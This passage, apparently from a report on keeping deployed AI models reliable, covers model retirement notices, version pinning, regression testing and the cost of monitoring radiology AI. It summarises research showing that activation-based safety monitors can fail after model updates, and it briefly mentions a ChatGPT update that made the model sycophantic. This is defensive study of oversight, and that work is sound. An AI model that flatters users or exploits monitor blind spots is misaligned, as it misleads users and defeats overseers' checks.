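| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Jun 11, 2026 | Dec 11, 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | Oct 1, 2026 | Apr 1, 2027 | 17 months | 6 months |
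| GPT-5.3 Chat | Mar 2026 | May 8, 2026 | Aug 10, 2026 | 5 months | 3 months |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each got half the promised minimum of six months, and the schedule doesn't explain why. Customers should therefore treat that minimum as a policy the supplier can depart from, unless a contract guarantees it.

OpenAI retires models from ChatGPT sooner than from the API. It released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026 and retired it from ChatGPT on October 14, less than six months later. The API still fully supported the model in late November. OpenAI released its successor in ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol, on July 9 and plans to remove that model from ordinary chats on December 23. Notice can also be short. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It had already withdrawn GPT-4o once, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after some paying customers said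 they needed more time.

A regulated user may need longer than the notice period to validate a replacement. Suppose a hospital needs 3,000 error-free cases to show that dangerous errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. At 1,000 new cases a month, GPT-4o's notice period would end before the hospital had analysed the results. At 300 a month, collecting the cases would take ten months, longer than any notice period in the table. A hospital with enough stored cases and known outcomes could test a replacement much faster. The manufacturer of a regulated device might still need a new authorisation, unless its change control plan already covered a different underlying model.

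Validation also leaves less time to use a model before it is withdrawn. A company that chose GPT-5 on its release day and spent six months validating it would have had ten months of use, and would have had to validate a successor during the last six. The outside test of Epic's second sepsis model collected data for about 19 months, three months longer than GPT-5's entire period of availability.

A supplier can also change which replacement it recommends. A reply in the forum thread *Clarification needed* quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's schedule that recommended GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5. By November the recommendation was GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI had released on September 29, ten weeks before GPT-5's shutdown. Customers who had already validated GPT-5.5 could still use it, but they would be moving to a model that was seven months old.

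### Monitors that stop working after an update

An update can also make a model's safety monitors unreliable. Some operators use activation monitors, small classifiers that use a language model's internal numbers to flag, for example, a harmful request. Developers train each monitor on one version of the model, so it may give wrong results if the next version arranges its internal numbers differently.

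Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on two fairly small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Duan trained the monitors on the original models to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then measured the unchanged monitors' AUC after twelve kinds of update.

The type of update mattered most. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of tests, and in about 14% the monitor ended with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable. Monitors for personal information were the most fragile, perhaps because some of the fine-tuning had deliberately changed how the model handled such information.

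A small fall in AUC could hide a larger practical loss. Across all updates, the typical monitor for harmful requests saw its AUC fall by only 0.024. But with false alarms limited to 1%, the share of harmful requests it caught fell by 10 percentage points.

The new version usually still contained the information but arranged it differently. Duan ran the same unlabelled text through the old and new versions and fitted a formula to translate the new internal numbers into the old ones. In a follow-up test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, since regaining half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, but the personal-information monitors returned almost to their original level.

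The 2,520 tests overlap heavily because they repeat the same few monitors at different depths in the same two models, so the percentages may not hold for larger systems. The repair also requires the old version, so it is worth keeping after an update. Customers of a closed hosted model usually can't see its internal numbers, so they depend on the supplier to recheck its own monitors and may have no way of knowing whether it did.

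### Pinning a version

Version pinning means requesting a fixed version of a model by its full name. A program pinned to a dated version of GPT-4o should not receive an update like the one OpenAI made to ChatGPT in April 2025. Pinning also lets a hospital state in its assurance case exactly which model its test results apply to.

Pinning a model version would not have helped with Anthropic's 2025 faults, because the model had not changed and the faults were in the systems around it. Pinning also does not keep settings from changing if the customer leaves them at their defaults. Claude Code users who had chosen their own reasoning level were not affected by the lower default in March 2026, so a developer should specify every setting that the supplier allows.

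Pinning a version also postpones change and can make the eventual change larger. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, which moves customers up two major generations at once. Luna was only three weeks old when the notice went out, so customers had little outside experience to draw on.

Customers who fine-tuned a hosted model are in a worse position. Their versions shut down with the underlying model. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose its version on January 14, 2027. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its last eligible customers eight days earlier, and the company can't simply repeat the work on a newer OpenAI model through the same service.

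### Regression tests on the customer's own cases

A regression test runs the same cases before and after a change to see whether anything has stopped working. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost. The customer's own cases are important because a supplier's general tests may contain nothing like them.

Testing on a set of cases works well for a planned replacement, because the customer has time to run both versions on the same cases. It is much less effective at detecting a fault that affects a small share of requests. In an invented example, a product's answers are normally wrong 10% of the time, but 30% of the time when a request reaches a faulty server. If 0.8% of requests reach a faulty server, the overall error rate rises to 10.16%. The error rate measured on 1,000 test cases typically varies by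 nearly 1 percentage point by chance, so a test of that size would not reveal the increase. Detecting it reliably would take more than 300,000 cases. If 16% of requests reach a faulty server, the error rate rises to 13.2%, and 1,000 cases would probably be enough to raise suspicion. A daily test of this size could therefore have detected a fault like Anthropic's at its worst, but not during its first three weeks.

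Test requests have to take the same route as real ones. At its peak, the misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own platform but 0.18% on Amazon's, so results from testing one platform would have been misleading about the other.

A customer also can't write a test for every failure. OpenAI's release process included many tests, but none for sycophancy. Having someone read a sample of real answers each week adds little work, and if the answers make that reader uneasy, their unease deserves more weight than OpenAI gave to its testers' unease.

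Customers should keep their tests outside the supplier's platform. OpenAI's service for running such tests is scheduled to close on November 30, 2026, along with its storage for reusable prompts. A customer who kept tests and prompts there would have to move them and replace the model within the same few months.

### Notice periods and running the model oneself

Notice periods help customers prepare for a model's withdrawal but give no warning of faults, and they can be too short for validating a replacement. A regulated customer can depend less on them by validating a second model in advance, ideally from a different supplier, and repeating the tests whenever either model changes. This roughly doubles the testing. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

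An organisation that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it if the supplier withdraws it, because it has the file and can run the same version even for ten years. It can also check that the file hasn't changed, keep the old version for comparison, and attach its own monitors to the model's activations.

But a hospital that runs a frozen model on its own servers has to do the supplier's job. Anthropic's 2025 faults came from routing, configuration and a compiler (software that translates programs into instructions for a chip). The hospital can make mistakes in all three, and it has fewer engineers to find them. It must also notice when new drugs and guidelines have made the model out of date.

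Self-hosting suits an organisation that needs a narrow task to work the same way for years and has staff who can run and test the model. Without such staff, a pinned hosted version is probably safer. The organisation should then start testing the next version soon after its release, because waiting for the retirement notice may not leave enough time.

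## Cheap deployment and the cost of continued assurance

Assurance means justified confidence, backed by current evidence, that a system still meets its safety and performance requirements. An organisation has to keep paying for it as long as it uses a model, while running the model on one more case costs almost nothing. An argument that organisations will spend too little on assurance starts from three premises:

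- Another copy of a model costs little.
- Assurance needs local outcomes, experts' time and repeated checks.
- Those who save money by deploying a model often don't bear the cost of errors that nobody notices.

If all three are true, an organisation can gain by using a model widely and checking it rarely, even when more checks would be worth their cost to everyone affected.

### What another copy costs

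Copying a model costs its developer almost nothing, but hospitals pay the price the developer sets. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* puts the licence for a single radiology application at roughly €10,000 to €100,000 a year, excluding deployment costs. If every hospital paid the same price, a hospital that used the software on 100,000 X-rays a year would pay €0.10 to €1 per X-ray, while one that used it on 5,000 would pay €2 to €20.

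The licence may not bring in any money either. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) describes such technology as a new cost to hospital IT budgets, and gives the example of software that drafts consultation notes, which insurers don't pay for as medical care. Deployment is therefore cheap per case mainly for hospitals with many cases. Expensive licences probably make assurance harder to fund, because a hospital that has just bought the software faces pressure to show savings.

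### X-rays that no radiologist reads

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers letting software report chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist. Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. British law doesn't yet allow this, because a human has to sign each report. A product from Oxipit has received the CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell a medical device in Europe.

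Suppose a hospital network takes 300,000 chest X-rays a year, and 100,000 of them show something abnormal. Its software has a sensitivity of 99.5% and a specificity of 50%. It clears 100,000 of the 200,000 normal films, but also 500 abnormal ones, so about 0.5% of the films it clears are misses. Radiologists have a third fewer films to read. The sensitivity and specificity are realistic, since Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99% and specificities of 28% to 67%.

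Radiologists miss abnormalities too, so the 500 misses are not necessarily worse than before. But when radiologists read every film, the hospital can compare their reports with the software's answers at little extra cost. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that this comparison was fairly common because it is simple to do. Once the software clears films alone, the hospital saves the work of reading them but no longer has human reports that could expose the software's errors on those films.

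Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared films. They doubt that waiting for staff to report harm would be enough, because people report few of the problems with medical devices. Random re-reading restores some of the lost evidence, but it takes up radiologists' time, and the software was attractive because radiologists were in short supply.

### How many films a check takes

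The network wants to know whether the miss rate among cleared films has doubled from 0.5% to 1%. In this example, that would mean the software's sensitivity had fallen from 99.5% to 99%. If $p_0$ is the usual miss rate and $p_1$ is the rate that the network wants to detect, the number of films to re-read is approximately

$$n=\frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

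Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. Setting $z_\beta$ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of an alarm if the miss rate really has doubled. With these values,

$$n=\frac{(1.645\times0.0705+0.842\times0.0995)^2}{0.005^2}\approx1{,}600.$$

In 1,600 films, the radiologists would expect 8 misses at the old rate and 16 at the new one. They could raise the alarm at 13 or more misses. The formula is an approximation, and the exact false-alarm rate with that threshold is about 6%.

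Quarterly checks require a radiologist to read 6,400 films a year, or 6.4% of the 100,000 cleared films. At two minutes a film, that takes about 213 hours, a small fraction of the more than 3,300 hours the network saves.

A small hospital can't do the same, because each check needs 1,600 films regardless of the hospital's size. A hospital that clears 5,000 films a year doesn't have the 6,400 needed for four checks. Even if it re-read every cleared film, collecting 1,600 would take almost four months. If a reading costs €10, the software saves this hospital €50,000 a year, but four full checks would cost €64,000. Properly checked autonomous reporting would therefore lose money there even if the software were free.

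Smaller increases take far more films to detect. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.75% requires about 5,700 films per check, and detecting a rise to 0.6% requires about 33,000. The rise to 0.6% would add 100 missed films a year in the network, but four checks able to detect it would need more films than the software clears.

The formula also assumes that the radiologist who re-reads a film is always right. If radiologists wrongly called 1% of normal films abnormal, their mistakes would look like misses by the software, and each check would need about 4,100 films. Having a second radiologist confirm each apparent miss would take fewer readings, usually adding only about 24 to a check of 1,600 films.

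### Published costs of monitoring

Few publications report what continued assurance costs in practice. According to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, Stanford took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work to audit two models for fairness and reliability. The labour, about 58 hours per model, is modest for a large hospital. The delay is more worrying, because a model or its patients can change in that time.

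That was a single audit, but continued monitoring needs permanent staff time. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes how the US health system UW Health used dashboards, weekly reviews and a governance group drawn from several professions. The article warns that hospitals that treat this work as general IT overhead may not notice that staff are giving up other work to do it. One of its sources, a report from a New York health system, listed the kinds of support needed but gave no costs in its abstract.

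Large institutions are still working out how to monitor their models. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic has released 17 of its own radiology algorithms into clinical practice since 2019 and has recently put more effort into monitoring them. They found few accounts of practical experience elsewhere, so a hospital planning a monitoring budget has to rely mostly on its own calculations.

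Checking costs much less when no expert has to supply the true outcomes, as with the model that predicts low blood sugar.

### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on these obstacles, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The researchers held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, companies, universities and other organisations. They also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The report is mainly about generative AI, but many of its findings apply to other models.

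Participants said organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. They mentioned the extra expense of having a person check results and of monitoring AI agents that carry out long tasks. They also found it hard to hire qualified people or train existing staff. One participant warned that an organisation without enough experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident.

Incentives were another obstacle. Participants described pressure to move fast even where mistakes have serious consequences, and said companies had little reason to report incidents. Some said too few rules required developers and deployers to consider harm to other people. Bureaucracy also discouraged monitoring. One participant said months could pass before an organisation approved a study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with people.

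Participants and papers both identified late, expensive or missing true outcomes as a barrier.

These findings support the argument's explanation of why organisations might spend too little. They don't show how often organisations do so, because Rao and colleagues didn't count those that had cut monitoring to save money, and they give no cost figures. For the two smaller workshops, they invited people who already worked on monitoring or had experience of it. These people know the obstacles well, but they may also be more inclined than most to think monitoring deserves more money.

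### Who pays for a missed finding

When software clears an X-ray that shows a tumour, the patient suffers most of the harm. The hospital may later pay for more difficult treatment, but it will pay compensation only if somebody connects the late diagnosis with the cleared X-ray.

Even when somebody notices, it may be unclear who is responsible. Nash and colleagues found no established rules for assigning responsibility for errors made by AI. The instructions for radiology software usually make the clinician who uses it responsible, a rule that is hard to apply when no clinician has looked at the film. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital.

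Suppose a hospital's checks cost €64,000 a year and prevent €100,000 of expected harm, so they are worth doing. If the hospital would bear only 30% of that harm, the checks save it only €30,000, and it is €34,000 better off without them.

Some operators bear part of the cost of their model's errors, which gives them a reason to check for those errors. A bank loses money when its model accepts applicants who don't repay, so it has good reason to look for that error. It has less reason to look for reliable applicants whom the model refused, because those applicants bear much of the loss. A national health service pays for both radiologists and later cancer treatment, so it has more reason to check than a hospital that may never see the patient again. Even in a national health service, the two costs may come out of different departments' budgets, years apart.

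### How many hospitals check their models

If organisations neglect assurance, surveys should show it. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) asked American hospitals that used predictive models whether they evaluated those models.

| Type of check | At least some models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 |
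|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

Only about 3% of hospitals said they did not monitor their models after launch, but another 18% answered "don't know". The survey usually went to the chief information officer, so the person most likely to know about a hospital's software sometimes didn't know whether anyone was monitoring the models.

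Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed the same 2024 survey but included a slightly wider group of hospitals. They found that 47% of hospitals did all three kinds of check for most or all of their models, and 33% did none of the three for most of their models. Of this second group, 28% were already using generative AI in their records systems.

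The rise between 2023 and 2024 is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument, that organisations always do as little as they can. But hospitals reported on themselves, and only 51% responded in 2024. The survey also didn't measure how thorough the checks were, so a hospital that looked at a dashboard once a year could give the same answer as one that re-read 6,400 X-rays.

Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals, urban hospitals and members of hospital groups were more likely to evaluate accuracy and bias locally. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes an earlier study that similarly found less evaluation at rural hospitals and those serving the most deprived areas. The pattern could be explained by checks costing about the same at every hospital, although small hospitals also find it harder to recruit specialists.

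The workload is also growing. More US hospitals now use generative AI than predictive AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, which uses a survey from April to October 2025. Everson and colleagues note that methods to ensure generative tools are safe and effective are still emerging. The surveys are consistent with underfunding, particularly at small hospitals, but they can't establish how much more any hospital should spend.

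### Automated monitoring

Software can monitor every film that passes through a system for much less than a radiologist would cost, and can detect unusual images or a sudden change in how many films the model clears. It can't determine whether a cleared film was really normal, so it doesn't replace the re-reading.

Limited access to models also makes them harder to monitor. Most monitoring of radiology AI still consists of people reviewing small labelled samples, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. Researchers have developed automatic ways to estimate how reliable each prediction is, but Stanford HAI says nearly all of them need the model's training data or internal numbers. Companies that sell closed products don't usually provide these.

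A hospital could instead have a second AI model read the films that the first one cleared. Suppose it flags 3,000 of the network's 100,000 cleared films, including 300 of the 500 misses. Radiologists who read the flagged films would find a miss in one in ten, compared with one in 200 in a random sample, and could correct the report before the patient came to harm.

However, the other 200 misses would stay hidden. If a new X-ray machine made both models miss the same abnormality, the number of misses found might not rise. The hospital would still need to re-read a random sample of the films both models classified as normal. Experts interviewed by KFF Health News also suggested using AI to monitor AI, with a person overseeing both, but acknowledged that this would cost hospitals even more. A second model makes errors cheaper to find, but it is an added expense for a hospital that currently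 does no re-reading.

### Pooling checks across hospitals

A small hospital can reduce its costs most by pooling with others. Suppose 20 hospitals each clear 5,000 films a year with the same software. Together they need to re-read 1,600 films a quarter, or 80 each. At €10 a reading, each hospital pays €3,200 a year. It keeps €46,800 of its €50,000 saving, enough to pay for a licence in the lower half of the published price range.

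A pooled check works well for a fault that affects every hospital, such as a bad software update, but poorly for a fault at a single hospital. If the miss rate doubled at one of the 20 hospitals, the combined rate would rise from 0.5% to 0.525%, and detecting that increase would take about 500,000 films. A hospital that buys a new X-ray machine therefore still needs a local check.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested whether hospitals could share monitoring without sharing patients' images. They installed the same platform at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in Britain. They ran two commercial products on 898 old chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other. Each trust processed its own X-rays and sent only summary results to a central dashboard.

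The platform looked for unusual images, changes in how often the products reported each finding, and changes in how often human readers agreed with them. It flagged 78 unusual images at the first trust, most of which had real problems such as poor positioning. It also raised alarms about four findings, three for one product and one for the other. Luis and colleagues had no true outcomes to compare with these alarms and note that some may have been due to chance because they ran so many tests.

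Readers' agreement with the software held steady at the first trust. At the second, it started at about 70% and rose over ten sessions. The readers there may have learned when the software was reliable, or they may have stopped questioning it, but the study couldn't determine which. This part of the platform depends on human readers, so it also couldn't monitor X-rays that nobody reads. Eight readers made 180 assessments each, or 1,440 in total, close to the 1,600 readings in one quarterly check.

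The study shows that the shared platform can run inside two hospital networks. The researchers left costs and staffing to future work and didn't test accuracy, so the study doesn't show that pooling reduces cost or detects misses. They also lost the second trust's data on images and outputs, because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they extracted it too late. A real monitoring programme could lose its evidence in the same way. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform, so an independent trial would be useful.

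Professional bodies can also spread the cost. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology programme that helps hospitals monitor how algorithms perform in use. The radiologists in the interview study recommended regional networks to support small hospitals.

### Checks scaled to risk

The X-ray network could check once a year instead of every quarter, which would cut the work from 6,400 readings a year to 1,600. But if the miss rate doubled just after a check, the software would miss an extra 500 abnormal films before the next annual check, compared with 125 before the next quarterly one. The hospital would save money by exposing its patients to more risk.

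Scaling checks to risk makes more sense when the time saved on low-risk checks goes to high-risk ones. A hospital might check its appointment-scheduling model less often and spend the time re-reading X-rays that were cleared as normal, where a mistake can delay a cancer diagnosis. It could also re-read more X-rays from patients at high risk. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal. If the hospital samples these patients more heavily, it has to correct for that when it estimates the overall miss rate.

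Someone has to judge the risks first, and there is no agreed way to do so. Participants in the NIST workshops were still asking whether monitoring should depend on risk, how often it should happen and who should do it.

### Supplier duties

A supplier can investigate a shared fault once and give all its customers the result, which lowers the total cost as pooling does. A supplier is less help with local faults, because it needs true outcomes from each hospital, and the hospital's own radiologists may have to provide them.

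Laws that require suppliers to monitor their products, as the European rules will, only partly move the cost to suppliers, who can recover the money through a higher licence fee. Moving the cost can still be worthwhile, because a supplier that has to pay for both the checks and the harm caused by missed errors has a reason to make its product more reliable and easier to check.

The supplier also has a reason not to look too hard for faults that could hurt its sales. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance. Hospitals could reduce this conflict of interest by having an independent group choose the sample of films and read them, even if the supplier paid for it.

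### Simpler models

A simpler model can have fewer inputs that might change or go missing, so it may need fewer repairs. But simpler models aren't always more stable. In the Veterans Affairs study of kidney injury, the regression models lost calibration faster than the more complex random forest.

Each check needs as many cases for a simple model as for a complex one, because the sample size depends on the miss rates and the certainty required. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 0.5% to 1%, for example, takes about 1,600 cases for any model. The operator saves on checks only if it has evidence that the model degrades slowly enough to check less often.

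No short formula can read a chest X-ray, but a hospital can use the software for the simpler task of moving urgent films to the front of the queue while radiologists still read all of them. Luis and colleagues cite a British trial that evaluated this use on more than 90,000 X-rays. The hospital gives up the saving in radiologists' time, but it can compare the software's answer for every film with a human report. This is the safer choice for a hospital that clears 5,000 films a year and has no pool to join.
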